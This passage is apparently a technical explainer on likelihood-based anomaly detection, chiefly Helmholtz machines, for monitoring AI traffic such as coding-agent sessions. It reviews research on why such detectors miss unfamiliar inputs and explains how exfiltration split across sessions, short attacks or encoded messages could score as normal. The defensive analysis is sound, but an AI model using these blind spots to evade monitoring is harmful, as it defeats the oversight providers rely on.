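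The gap also tends to be larger on new data. *Generalization Gap in Amortized Inference* (2022) explains that a recognition network can overfit, so that its Q is close to the posterior for training examples but not for others. A more flexible family of distributions doesn't fix this. Both of these older papers concern variational autoencoders, but the overfitting argument also applies to a Helmholtz machine that trains its recognition network on real logs. Its builder should therefore compare new events with held-out normal events, because ordinary new traffic would look odd compared with the training events.

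### Estimating the likelihood by sampling

Importance sampling can remove most of the gap from the score without changing the recognition network. It draws K explanations from the recognition network and averages their weights, w = P(x, h) / Q(h | x), which are the same weights used in reweighted wake-sleep. The average estimates the likelihood, and its negative logarithm is the score. Dividing by Q corrects for explanations that the network draws too often by giving them smaller weights.

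Bornschein and Bengio point out that the likelihood estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average over many repetitions, but its logarithm is too low on average, which makes the score too high. This bias shrinks as K grows.

For example, when recognition is undecided for the event (1,1,1), a draw of "coding" has weight 0.0036 / 0.5 = 0.0072, and a draw of "chat" has weight 0.00025. With K = 1, the score is either 7.12 or 11.97 bits, with equal probability. The average is 9.54 bits, which is again the free energy. The average score falls to 8.81 bits with K = 2 and to 8.14 with K = 10, close to the exact 8.07.

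Each draw takes a pass through both networks, so the computation per event grows in proportion to K. Bornschein and Bengio typically used 5 samples in training but 100,000 for the final test results. At Salesforce's 1.8 million prompts a day, 100,000 samples per prompt would mean about 2 million passes a second, while 5 samples would mean about 100. A provider could score every event with a few samples, then use many samples to rescore only those near or above the threshold. Each threshold would have to be set using normal events scored with the same K as the events it applies to, because the bias depends on K.

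How many samples are enough depends on how close Q is to the posterior. A common measure is the sampling efficiency,

(Σ w)² / (K · Σ w²),

which is 1 when all the weights are equal. *BilbyFlow* (2026), a tool for gravitational-wave astronomy, uses sampling efficiency to check its own recognition network. At 50% efficiency, it takes about 20,000 draws to get the equivalent of 10,000 from the true posterior. The astronomers regard anything above about 1% as good, which means accepting up to 100 draws for each useful one. That is reasonable for a rare astronomical signal, but expensive for millions of prompts.

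The measured efficiency can also be badly wrong when the recognition network is confident and mistaken. Suppose the network gives (1,1,1) a 99% chance of being chat. The true efficiency is about 1%, but with K = 10, there is a 90% chance that all ten draws are "chat". The ten weights are then identical, so the measured efficiency is 100%, and the score is 12.95 bits, nearly 5 bits too high. In the remaining 10% of cases, at least one draw is "coding". Its very large weight dominates the average, and the score drops to 4.8 bits or less, which makes the suspicious session look fairly ordinary.

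A better check is to compare the weights of different explanations of an event, since with exact recognition they all equal the likelihood. For (1,1,1), both 0.0036 / 0.9664 and 0.000125 / 0.0336 give 0.0037. In *BayesFlow 2*, Kühmichel, Olischläger and colleagues (2026) describe the spread of such estimates across hidden values as a measure of approximation error. The explanations don't have to come from the recognition network. If half of them came from the generative model's 50–50 prior, "coding" would soon appear, and its weight, almost 3,000 times that of "chat", would make the mistake obvious.

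### Recognition of unfamiliar inputs

Ordinary wake-sleep trains the recognition network only on fantasies, so training does not determine its output for a real event that resembles none of them.

The best evidence on what happens next comes from the sciences, where researchers write a simulator, of an epidemic for example, and run it many times with known parameters. They then train a network to infer the parameters from the simulated data. This is called neural posterior estimation. It is a form of amortised inference, which means that the network is trained once and then gives quick answers for every later observation. McNamara, Loper and Regier (2025) note in *Globally Convergent Variational Inference* that the method's training objective is equivalent to the sleep phase of reweighted wake-sleep. The simulator takes the place of the generative model, but researchers write it by hand instead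 of learning it from data.

McNamara and colleagues also prove that training on this objective comes arbitrarily close to the best possible solution, given a sufficiently wide network and some technical conditions. In their experiments, it produced better posteriors than training on the free energy, which often got stuck in poor local optima. But the objective is an average over data that the model itself generates, so a network could be nearly optimal by this standard and still be badly wrong about inputs that the model almost never generates.

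*Robust Amortized Bayesian Inference with Self-Consistency Losses on Unlabeled Data* (Mishra, Habermann and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this on a problem with a known answer. The hidden causes were ten numbers drawn from a standard bell curve, and the observation was the same ten numbers with noise added. After training on 1,024 simulations, the network failed completely on observations whose ten values were all close to 2. Its posterior shrank almost to a point when it should have stayed as wide as before. These observations were not especially extreme, since the simulator's probabilities imply that about 3% of simulated observations lie at least as far from the centre.

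A small mismatch between simulator and reality can also cause overconfidence. In *Robust Amortized Simulation-Based Inference via Learned Error Models*, O'Callaghan, Mandel and Gilmore (2025) measured how often regions with a stated probability of containing the true parameters actually contained them. Their measure is 0 when the stated probabilities are right on average, and −0.5 when the regions never contain the true parameters. On an epidemic simulation, standard neural posterior estimation scored 0.02, but its score fell to −0.45 when they moved 5% of the infections recorded at weekends to Mondays.

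Markov chain Monte Carlo, which explores the explanations of one observation step by step, is slower but doesn't have this particular weakness. Kühmichel and colleagues explain that if it converges, it gives the posterior that the assumed model implies, even when that model describes reality poorly, whereas a trained network's output can deviate from that posterior. Blechschmidt, Ernst and colleagues (2026), in *Flow Matching for Fast Posterior Sampling in Bayesian Inverse Problems*, also found that amortised inference became less accurate for observations that are atypical under the prior, and for those that determine the causes very precisely. They attribute this to training covering everything the simulator can produce, while Markov chain Monte Carlo concentrates on the observation at hand.

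Blechschmidt and colleagues combine the two. Their sampler takes a proposal from the trained network and accepts or rejects it by comparing its weight with that of the current explanation. In the long run, its samples follow the exact posterior, and the acceptance record gives an estimate of the network's accuracy. A provider would have enough compute to run the sampler on the few events that reach a reviewer, but not on all traffic.

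Overconfidence in the recognition network raises an event's anomaly score. If the network in the ten-number problem centres the posterior correctly but makes it a tenth as wide as it should be, the recognition gap is about 2.6 bits per number, or 26 bits in total. The detector would flag the event mainly because of this recognition error.

This gap could help catch unfamiliar inputs, but a builder can't rely on it. Its size depends on how the network extrapolates, and retraining with a different random start could change it. A large gap also doesn't indicate harm, since the COBOL module from the old invoicing system could produce one as easily as an attack could. For each flagged event, it is therefore worth recording both the likelihood score from many samples and the amount by which the free energy exceeds it. If that excess is the main reason the event was flagged, the recognition network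 probably explained the event poorly. A related approach, likelihood regret, measures how much the score improves after refitting the explanation to the single event.

Mishra and colleagues also reduced the recognition error by adding a penalty for uneven weights to the training objective, computed on real observations whose causes were unknown. In the ten-number problem, as few as four such observations clearly improved the posterior. With the default of 32, the posterior stayed accurate even for observations far from all the training data. On air passenger data from 15 European countries, the network trained with real data from eight countries agreed closely with a slow reference method for all but one country.

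The penalty worked less well when the researchers had to estimate the likelihood with another network. A Helmholtz machine has an advantage here because it can compute P(x, h) exactly for any explanation h. Unlabelled logs are also plentiful. Better recognition would bring the free energy closer to the negative log-likelihood, and the detector would then depend more on whether the likelihood itself separates unfamiliar inputs from normal ones.

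### Wrong explanations with normal scores

The opposite failure is harder to notice. An unfamiliar input may closely resemble something familiar, and the machine then gives it a wrong explanation and a normal score.

Scientists who use amortised inference already check for unfamiliar data with scores much like the Helmholtz machine's. *Simulation-Based Inference* (2025), a practical guide, recommends fitting a density model to the simulated data and looking for real observations with exceptionally low likelihood. It also suggests estimating the likelihood by importance sampling, with the trained network proposing the explanations. These checks matter because the network's output may not show that the data is unfamiliar. *A Review of Diffusion-based Simulation-Based Inference* (2025) describes a "silent failure" in which a network confidently underestimates the peak storm surge of a rare Category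 5 hurricane.

O'Callaghan and colleagues describe a case that such a check could miss. Their simulator models a pendulum that swings forever with the same amplitude, but the real observations came from a damped pendulum, whose swing shrank to 37% of its starting size over the ten-second recording. The inference network worked from a short learned summary of the motion, in which damping appears mainly as a smaller amplitude. A damped pendulum therefore looks like an undamped one with a smaller swing, so it may not look out-of-distribution.

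The network inferred the wrong amplitudes and frequencies with almost no uncertainty. Standard neural posterior estimation scored −0.47 on the measure of overconfidence, close to the worst possible value, and so did the method that O'Callaghan and colleagues had designed to cope with inaccurate simulators. The error can also grow gradually. In the pendulum tests of *Information-Preserving Domain Transfer with Unlabeled Data in Misspecified Simulation-Based Inference* (2026), direct inference put less and less probability near the correct parameters as the damping increased.

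More samples or better recognition would not solve this problem, because even the exact posterior of the undamped model is wrong. The generative model does not include damping as a cause, and another cause fits the summary well. O'Callaghan and colleagues conclude that such cases need stronger information, such as a set of real observations with known parameters.

The same could happen with a coding agent that copies a few customer records in each of several hundred sessions. If the flags record that the agent read a customer file, but not how many records it took or where they went, each session looks like a short report for a customer. The score is low, the recognition gap is small, and the machine assigns high probability to the explanation "preparing a report". The builder would probably need some labelled examples to identify which extra features would reveal the theft.

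### Finding the surprising part of an event

The description length is a sum over units, so a reviewer can see how many bits each unit contributed. If the generative model gave a unit probability p of being on, the unit contributes −log₂ p bits when it is on and −log₂ (1 − p) bits when it is off. Averaging these contributions over the explanations in Q breaks the score down by unit. The entropy of Q is subtracted from the hidden units' contribution.

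| Part of the event | (1,1,0), exact recognition | (1,1,1), exact recognition | (1,1,1), undecided recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden cause, less entropy | 0.94 | 0.79 | 0.00 |
| Reads a file | 0.17 | 0.26 | 1.74 |
| Runs tests | 0.35 | 0.46 | 2.32 |
| Calls an outside address | 0.01 | 6.57 | 5.48 |
| Total in bits (parts are rounded) | 1.48 | 8.07 | 9.54 |

With exact recognition, 6.57 of the 8.07 bits come from the outside call, so the reviewer knows to look at the address first. Undecided recognition makes this harder to see, because the file read and the test run appear to contribute about 4 bits between them. Both are normal in a coding session and look odd only because half of the average assumes that the session is chat. It would make sense to recompute the breakdown with many weighted samples before showing it to anyone.

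A machine with several hidden layers also gives a score in bits for each layer. Suppose the top layer represents jobs, the next layer represents activities within a job, and the bottom layer holds the flags. In a bug-fixing session, the activity "sending a customer their data" might have a probability of 1/1,000, so it would add about 10 bits to the middle layer's score. The email flag would then add little, because emails are normal for that activity. The `git bisect` command, which appears in one call in ten thousand, could add about 13 bits to the bottom layer's score while the job and the activities remain ordinary.

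The harmless command has the higher total, so the score alone would put it first in the queue. The breakdown gives the reviewer a reason to reverse the order, since one session contains a rare command within a normal task and the other contains an activity that doesn't belong to the task. This comparison requires hidden units whose meanings a person can recognise, which Frey and colleagues achieved for pictures of bars only with special settings. If the units have no clear meaning, the reviewer can still interpret each flag's contribution to the total, because the builder chose what each flag stands for.

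## Why unfamiliar inputs can score as normal

Even perfect recognition would leave a weakness in the likelihood itself. Inputs from an unfamiliar source sometimes score lower than the data the model learned from, so an alarm for high scores misses them. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues found this in several types of model in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018), and other researchers have since proposed explanations and fixes. Nearly all of the evidence comes from images.

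### House numbers and photographs

Nalisnick and colleagues mainly used Glow, a normalizing flow. A flow is a reversible network that turns each input into a list of numbers with a simple, known distribution. Because the conversion loses no information, a flow can compute an input's density exactly, so a recognition gap cannot explain odd results.

They trained one model on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and another on FashionMNIST, a set of grey pictures of clothing. Then they scored new images from the same sets and from unfamiliar ones. The table gives average scores in bits per dimension, which is the score divided by the number of values in an image (3,072 for a colour photograph).

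| Training data | Test data | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | New CIFAR-10 photographs | 3.46 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | House numbers | 2.39 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | Images of a single colour | 0.59 |
| FashionMNIST clothing | New FashionMNIST clothing | 2.96 |
| FashionMNIST clothing | Handwritten digits | 1.83 |

The model had never seen the house numbers, which came from SVHN, a set of crops from street photographs. They still scored about 3,300 bits lower, on average, than new photographs of the familiar kind. The whole distribution of scores was lower, so the difference wasn't caused by a few extreme images.

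An autoregressive model and a variational autoencoder made the same errors. The autoencoder's result matters most here because, of the models tested, it is the most similar to a Helmholtz machine. The effect occurs in only one direction. When the researchers trained Glow on house numbers, the photographs scored higher, as unfamiliar inputs should.

Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained models barely changed the result. Stopping training early didn't help either, because house numbers scored lower than photographs throughout training.

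Nalisnick and colleagues attribute the result to the spread of the data. The two sets have roughly the same average image, but the pixel values of house numbers vary less around it. Summed over the image, the variance in the first colour channel is 49.6 for house numbers and 61.9 for CIFAR-10 photographs. House numbers therefore lie closer to the centre of the photographs' distribution, where the density is higher. For a restricted type of flow, an approximate calculation predicts the error whatever the trained weights are. The explanation also predicts that fading an image towards mid-grey should lower its score, and it did for both sets.

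*OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) reports the same problem outside images, in recordings of brain activity. Resampling made the recordings smoother and unlike the training data, yet their likelihood rose, and the most heavily altered recordings had the highest likelihood.

### Simple inputs take few bits

Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019) suggested in *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models* that the likelihood mostly reflects how simple an input is. They scored a dozen sets of images with models trained on CIFAR-10. Single-colour images scored lowest, meaning they had the highest likelihood, followed by handwritten characters and digits on plain backgrounds. Random noise scored highest.

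They then simplified the noise in steps, averaging it over larger and larger blocks until each image was a single colour. The score fell at every step. Across all the image sets, the correlation between likelihood and compressed file size was −0.9 or stronger. File size alone picked out unfamiliar images about as well as the trained model did.

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, give a mathematical reason. If events come from a source S, their average score under a model P is

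average score = H(S) + KL(S ‖ P),

where H(S) is the entropy of the source, a measure of how varied its events are, and the second term is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the source to the model. Only the divergence indicates that a source is unfamiliar. If the source has much lower entropy than the training data, its average score can be lower even though its divergence is large. The formula holds for on-off data as well as for continuous data, so it applies to a binary Helmholtz machine.

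Suppose a model has 1,000 independent flags, each on with probability 10%, and describes ordinary traffic perfectly. Each flag adds 0.15 bits to the score if it is off and 3.32 bits if it is on. Ordinary events have about 100 flags on and score 469 bits on average, with a standard deviation of 30. This average score comes entirely from entropy, because the divergence between the model and ordinary traffic is zero.

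Suppose an unfamiliar program always sends the same event, with 50 flags on. This traffic has zero entropy and a divergence of about 310 bits, so its score is also about 310 bits, more than five standard deviations below the ordinary average. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem also derive a bound on how often such errors occur, which here guarantees that the unfamiliar event scores lower than a random ordinary one at least 96% of the time.

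Serrà and colleagues correct the score by subtracting an estimate of complexity:

corrected score = −log₂ P(x) − L(x),

where L(x) is the length in bits of the input after lossless compression. A simple unfamiliar image has a low likelihood score but an even smaller compressed size, so the corrected score is high. This is a form of likelihood ratio, with the compressor as the second model.

They also tried a two-sided score, which measures how far an input's score is from the training average in either direction. The table shows the AUROC of each score for Glow trained on CIFAR-10.

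| Unfamiliar images | Original score | Complexity subtracted | Two-sided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single colour | 0.024 | 1.000 | 0.963 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.001 | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| House numbers | 0.083 | 0.950 | 0.845 |
| Traffic signs | 0.609 | 0.931 | 0.689 |
| Celebrity faces | 0.621 | 0.863 | 0.458 |
| CIFAR-100, other photographs | 0.582 | 0.736 | 0.576 |

The correction helped in every row, but its success depends on the compressor. For a Glow model trained on clothing, the AUROC on handwritten digits was 0.997 with FLIF, 0.841 with PNG and 0.493 with JPEG2000, which is no better than guessing. Serrà and colleagues recommend using the best compressor available, but a builder without examples of unfamiliar inputs cannot directly check that choice.

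The correction can also worsen a detector that already works. In *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024) tested it on a flow trained on house numbers. The plain likelihood separated photographs from house numbers with an AUROC of 0.987, and subtracting the complexity reduced this to 0.771. For faces, the AUROC fell from 0.996 to 0.639. They point out that researchers often leave these easy cases out of their comparisons.

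In AI traffic, a standard compressor could estimate the complexity of a long prompt. It would be of little use on a short vector of flags, because the vector has no repeated patterns to exploit and the compressor's overhead would make up most of the output. The number of flags that are on might be a usable substitute, but that is conjecture.

### The most probable event may never occur

In the model with 1,000 flags, the most probable event is the one with every flag off. Its score is 152 bits, a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁶, so it would never turn up in practice. Nearly all of the traffic consists of events with between 70 and 130 flags on, because there are so many of them, even though each is far less probable than the event with every flag off. Information theorists call such a collection the typical set. Its members all have scores close to the average.

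Continuous data behaves the same way. A standard bell curve in 3,072 dimensions is densest at its centre, but nearly all samples lie about 55 units away. The centre scores roughly 2,200 bits lower than a typical sample.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, therefore proposed to flag scores that are too low as well as too high. Their test works on batches of inputs:

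1. Compute the average score of the training data.
2. Draw many batches of a fixed size from held-out normal data, and record how far each batch's average lies from the training average.
3. Set a threshold that 99% of these distances stay below.
4. Flag a new batch if its average lies further away than the threshold, in either direction.

The table shows the share of unfamiliar batches that the test flagged. The test wrongly flagged 0% to 5% of normal batches in these experiments.

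| Model and training data | Unfamiliar images | Batches of 2 | Batches of 10 | Batches of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow, house numbers | CIFAR-10 photographs | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Flow, CIFAR-10 photographs | House numbers | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| Flow, ImageNet photographs | CIFAR-10 photographs | 2% | 20% | 74% |
| Autoencoder, clothing | Printed letters | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Autoregressive model, clothing | Printed letters | 1% | 1% | 1% |

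The last two rows use the same data, but the letters were easy to detect with only one of the two models. The autoregressive model gave letters and clothing almost identical distributions of scores, so no rule based on the score could separate them. The same happened with a flow trained on celebrity faces and tested on CIFAR-10 photographs.

Such coincidences are easy to construct. In the model with 1,000 flags, every event with exactly 100 flags on scores 469 bits, even if an attacker chose all 100. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem say the limitation arises because the test accounts for the entropy of the training data but not that of the incoming data. The incoming data's low entropy can therefore cancel out its high divergence.

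A provider would also need to decide which events belong in a batch. Grouping by account or by connected system seems natural, and it might suit the COBOL module from the coding agent's log, which produces hundreds of similar events. But one stolen file in a batch of ordinary work would barely change the average. For single inputs, the nearest equivalent is the two-sided score in the previous table, which raised the AUROC for house numbers from 0.083 to 0.845 but lowered it for faces from 0.621 to 0.458.

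Two recent papers use more than the total score. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) uses a flow to convert each input back into noise and tests whether the result looks like Gaussian noise. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) also works on batches, but keeps the likelihoods from every node of the model.

### High density in thin regions

Kamkari and colleagues ask why models trained on photographs assign a high density to images of house numbers, yet never generate anything like them. This can happen because the probability of a region is roughly its density times its volume, so a very thin region can have a high density and almost no probability.

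They illustrate this with a model made of two three-dimensional clusters. One is a flat disc, which represents the training data, and the other is a thin rod. Suppose both are 0.001 units thick and 1 unit across or long, and only 1% of the model's samples come from the rod. The density at the centre of the rod is then about ten times that at the centre of the disc, so a point on the rod gets the better score even though the model rarely produces one.

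The rod has fewer directions in which a point can move without leaving the cluster. Kamkari and colleagues call the number of such directions the local intrinsic dimension, which is 1 for the rod and 2 for the disc. Simple images have a low intrinsic dimension because they can vary in fewer ways. Their method estimates this number from the trained model and flags an input in either of two cases:

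- its density is low
- its density is high but its intrinsic dimension is low.

For a flow trained on CIFAR-10, this method raised the AUROC from 0.063 to 0.936 on house numbers, but only from 0.391 to 0.655 on faces. Unlike the complexity correction, the method left the easy cases unchanged, at 0.987 and 0.996.

These figures are somewhat optimistic. The method has two thresholds, and the researchers calculated the AUROC from the best pair at each false positive rate. Finding the best pair requires examples of the unfamiliar data, but a provider would have to fix both thresholds in advance.

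It is less clear why the thin regions should coincide with real images the model has never seen. Kamkari and colleagues cite earlier findings that flows concentrate on relations between neighbouring pixels, which many kinds of image share. Poor fit may also contribute. If photographs and house numbers have no images in common, a perfect model of photographs would give house numbers zero density and an infinite score, but Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem note that this doesn't happen in practice.

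The method currently works only for flows and diffusion models (image generators that learn to remove noise). Kamkari and colleagues expect it could extend to variational autoencoders. A Helmholtz machine with on-off visible units has no directions of movement to count, and it gives each event a probability instead of a density. The nearest equivalent to a thin region is a small group of events that are each fairly probable but together make up little of the traffic. In the model with 1,000 flags, these are the events with few flags on.

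*Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026) shows mathematically that increasing the entropy of unfamiliar inputs can improve detection. Its method ordered the scores correctly on ten pairs of datasets, including some where the plain likelihood already worked.

### Even a perfect density depends on the units

The explanations so far don't rule out that a better model would help. Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that for continuous data, it might not. They start from the principle that whether something is an anomaly shouldn't depend on how it is represented. With unlimited data, a detector should therefore give the same answer after any reversible change of representation, but a detector based on density can give a different one.

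Suppose a provider records how long each session lasts. On a logarithmic scale, the lengths follow a bell curve centred on 100 seconds, and one standard deviation is a factor of ten. The provider knows this distribution exactly. It could store each length in seconds, as a logarithm, or as a percentile (the share of sessions that are shorter).

| Stored as | Score of a 1-second session | Score of a 100-second session |
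|---|---|---|
| Logarithm (base 10) of seconds | 4.21 bits | 1.33 bits |
| Seconds | 5.41 bits | 9.17 bits |
| Percentile, from 0 to 1 | 0 bits | 0 bits |

The 1-second session is the more surprising of the two on the logarithmic scale and the less surprising in seconds. In percentiles, the two are equally surprising. All three models are perfect, and each version of the data can be converted into the others without loss.

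The differences arise because density is probability per unit. When a conversion turns x into z, the new density is the old one divided by the rate at which z changes with x:

p(z) = p(x) / |dz/dx|.

On a base-10 logarithmic scale, the unit from 1 to 10 seconds spans 9 seconds, and the unit from 100 to 1,000 seconds spans 900. Measuring session length in seconds instead therefore spreads longer sessions over a wider range, which lowers their density.

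Le Lan and Dinh prove more generally that, for practically any ranking of inputs, some reversible conversion that changes only one variable makes the densities match that ranking. With two or more variables, a conversion can even swap the densities of a normal point and an anomaly without changing the overall distribution. The typicality test also fails, because converting to percentiles gives every session exactly the average score.

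Choosing whether to store session lengths in seconds or as logarithms is an ordinary decision, but each option implies an assumption about anomalies. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Järve, Haavel and Kull, 2025) shows that the likelihood is the best possible detector if unfamiliar data is spread evenly over the space of inputs. Storing seconds therefore amounts to assuming that an unfamiliar session is equally likely to last any number of seconds, up to some limit, while storing logarithms amounts to assuming that every order of magnitude is equally likely. The second assumption seems more sensible for session lengths, but we can't confirm it from records of ordinary traffic.

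### Relabelling, merging and dropping flags

The proof covers only continuous inputs. A Helmholtz machine with on-off visible units assigns probabilities rather than densities. Giving each event its own new label, whether by renaming the tools, reversing the meaning of a flag or reordering the flags, does not change the event's true probability. A trained machine's scores might still differ between labellings, but only because it fits the data imperfectly and one labelling might be easier to learn than another.

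Merging events changes their probabilities. Suppose `git bisect` makes up one call in ten thousand and all `git` commands together make up one in five. With its own flag, `git bisect` takes 13.3 bits. If the builder uses a single flag for all `git` commands, `git bisect` takes 2.3 bits and looks ordinary.

Splitting has the opposite effect. If one call in fifty is an email, recording only that a call is an email takes 5.6 bits. If the builder also records which of 1,000 equally common recipients it went to, every email takes another 10 bits, whether or not it is legitimate. Le Lan and Dinh mention similar arbitrary choices for text, such as how to divide it into tokens and which language to use.

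Dropping a feature, such as the recipient's address, merges all events that differ only in that feature, so the encoding determines part of the ranking before training starts. Le Lan and Dinh accept this when the choice is deliberate, because it builds in knowledge about which differences matter. That justification does not cover features that a builder keeps only because the logging system records them.

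Embeddings have the same problem as other continuous data. A Helmholtz machine with Gaussian outputs gives densities rather than probabilities, so rescaling the embedding unevenly would change which events look unusual. Keeping only the sign of each value would give probabilities again, but it would lose detail.

### Likelihoods of learned representations

If the choice of representation matters so much, likelihood might work better as a score with a good one. Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025) tested this on a large scale in *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*. They used an encoder network that another team had already trained to turn each image into a list of several hundred to a few thousand numbers. Then they trained a diffusion model on these lists and used its likelihood as the score.

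The familiar data was ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, and the unfamiliar data came from four other collections. The table gives the average AUROC for several encoders. For comparison, it includes a simple method that measures the distance to nearby training examples.

| Encoder | Likelihood | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| ViT, trained with labels | 0.952 | 0.925 |
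| DINOv2, trained without labels | 0.932 | 0.931 |
| DINO, trained without labels | 0.872 | 0.873 |
| ResNet-50d, trained with labels | 0.832 | 0.897 |
| MAE, trained without labels | 0.638 | 0.666 |

With a good encoder, the likelihood works well and needs no labels of its own. But the choice of encoder matters much more than the choice of detector. One encoder, MAE, learns by filling in missing patches of images, which may preserve the low-level detail that causes trouble in raw pixels. On one collection of plant and animal photographs, the likelihood score computed from MAE's features had an AUROC of 0.414, worse than guessing.

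The encoder should also suit the subject. In a test on microscope images, Ding and colleagues treated healthy tissue as familiar and tumours as unfamiliar. The AUROC was 0.894 with an encoder trained on tissue samples and 0.613 with DINO, which was trained on everyday photographs.

Even the best result leaves too many errors for a busy service. With ViT, when one error rate was held at 5%, the other was still 23%.

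Results differ on whether a better density model makes a better detector. Ding and colleagues trained many versions of their diffusion model on DINOv2 representations and found that the versions with better likelihoods on familiar data were also better at detection. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) reports the opposite for a simple Gaussian model, where making the fit steadily worse steadily improved detection.

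The same paper explains how this can happen with a single variable. The best-fitting bell curve is centred on the familiar data. But if the unfamiliar data lies to the right, a curve centred far to the left ranks familiar data above unfamiliar data more reliably, despite fitting the familiar data very poorly. The paper concludes that generative models are "not a principled solution" to the problem. That seems too strong as practical advice, given how well the likelihood did with ViT and DINOv2. But the example means that a builder can't rely on the likelihood of held-out normal events to choose between detectors.

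The closest evidence for traffic is that Chen and colleagues' Gaussian mixture performed fairly well. Like the work on images, it used representations from a large network trained for another purpose. A Helmholtz machine that starts from raw flags has to learn its representation from the provider's logs alone. Using a language model's embeddings as inputs might therefore help more than improving the wake-sleep training, but nobody has tested this.

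### Partly trained models

If a better fit can make detection worse, stopping the training early might help. *OOD Detection with Immature Models* (Montazeran and Köthe, 2025) tested this by training Glow on nine image datasets and comparing early versions with the final ones, which had made 250 passes through the data. For a model trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on traffic signs, the AUROC of the plain likelihood fell from 0.631 after 50 passes to 0.550 at the end.

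Most of the paper's results use a different score, based on the size of the gradient, which measures how strongly a single input would change the model's weights if training continued on it. An unfamiliar input should change the weights more. After ten training passes through the house numbers, this score separated them from faces with an AUROC of 0.985, compared with 0.938 after full training.

Early versions often did at least as well as the final ones. One exception was a model trained on ImageNet photographs, whose AUROC on house numbers rose from 0.895 after 40 passes to 0.999 after full training. The stopping point varied between datasets, from 1 pass to 150, and choosing it well would require examples of unfamiliar data. In the 2018 experiment, house numbers had the lower score at every stage of training, so early stopping doesn't always fix the plain likelihood.

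Montazeran and Köthe tested only Glow, and only on images. Trying the gradient score on a Helmholtz machine would take little extra computation, because the wake phase already computes a change for every generative weight. A builder could run the wake phase on a new event without applying the changes, and record the total size of the changes in each layer. It would make sense to save several versions of the machine during training and compare them on a small set of known attacks.

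### What to expect from AI traffic

The bias towards simple inputs should carry over to traffic, since the entropy formula applies to any data. Its effect depends partly on the number of features. In the model with independent flags, the difference in score between an ordinary event and an empty one grows in proportion to the number of flags, while the standard deviation of scores grows only with the square root of that number. With 1,000 flags, the empty event scores more than ten standard deviations below the average. With ten flags, it scores about one standard deviation below and makes up 35% of ordinary traffic. The bias should therefore matter less for a compact encoding than for a large vocabulary of word flags.

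Several kinds of misuse are simple in this sense. A theft may take two calls, while an ordinary coding session takes thirty. A script that tries the same harmful request on many accounts produces events that barely vary. An encoded message, like a prompt in an unfamiliar language, sets few word flags. Each could score below the average for ordinary work, although a very unusual flag or combination of flags would still raise the score.

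It is unknown whether the effect is as strong in AI traffic as in images. Neighbouring pixels are usually similar, and much of an image's score depends on how smoothly they change. Flags for tools and permissions have no comparable smoothness. Real flags also depend on each other, so a session with unusually few of them might break patterns the machine has learned, which would raise the session's score.

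A builder can measure the bias in two ways without any examples of misuse. The first is to calculate the correlation between the score and the number of flags set, or the length of the prompt. If it is as strong as the 0.9 that Serrà and colleagues found between likelihood and file size, the score mostly measures size. The second adapts their noise experiment. The builder deletes more and more calls at random from ordinary sessions and scores what remains. If the score falls steadily as the sessions stop making sense, the detector will probably miss short attacks too.

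## Scores that compare two explanations of the same event

A likelihood score depends only on how common an event is in ordinary traffic. The chance that the event is misuse also depends on how common such events are in misuse, which a model can't learn from ordinary traffic alone. The scores in this section add a second explanation of the event and measure the difference between the two.

### The best possible ranking

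Let N(x) be the probability of event x in normal traffic, M(x) its probability among misuse, and α the share of all events that are misuse. Bayes' rule gives

P(misuse | x) = α · M(x) / [α · M(x) + (1 − α) · N(x)] = 1 / [1 + (1 − α) / (α · R(x))],

where R(x) = M(x) / N(x) is the likelihood ratio. The event enters the formula only through R, and a higher R always means a higher probability of misuse. The share α affects how high the probabilities are, but not the order of the events.

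The Neyman-Pearson lemma, a 1933 result in statistics, leads to the same ranking without α. The lemma is that, for a given false positive rate, no detector catches more misuse than one that flags the events with the highest ratios M(x)/N(x). Flagging an event adds N(x) to the false positive rate and M(x) to the share of misuse caught, so starting with the highest ratios catches the most misuse before the false positive rate reaches its limit.

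The likelihood score gives only N(x). In bits, the ratio is the event's code length under the normal model minus its code length under a misuse model. The table adds an invented misuse model to the earlier three-flag example.

| Event (file, tests, outside call) | Score in bits | Probability among misuse | Ratio | Ratio in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,1,1) | 9.36 | 0.001 | 0.66 | −0.61 |
| (1,0,1) | 8.25 | 0.45 | 137 | 7.10 |
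| (1,1,1) | 8.07 | 0.25 | 67 | 6.07 |
| (0,0,1) | 5.54 | 0.02 | 0.93 | −0.10 |

The other four events have no outside call. They share the remaining misuse probability, and their ratios are all below 1.

The event (0,1,1), which runs tests and calls an outside address without reading a file, has the highest score because almost nobody does it. Almost no thief does it either, so its ratio is low. Suppose the provider accepts a false positive rate of 0.7%. A detector based on the ratio flags (1,0,1) and (1,1,1) and catches 70% of the misuse. A detector based on the score flags (0,1,1) first and can then flag only one of the other two without exceeding 0.7%, so it catches 45%.

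The score would give the best ranking if the ratio always rose as the normal probability fell. Järve and colleagues show that this requires any two events with the same normal probability to be equally probable in the unfamiliar data too. The simplest case is an even spread, where M(x) is the same for every event. Real misuse is unlikely to be spread this way. In the model with 1,000 flags, it would have to set each flag by a coin toss and have about 500 flags on, compared with about 100 for ordinary traffic.

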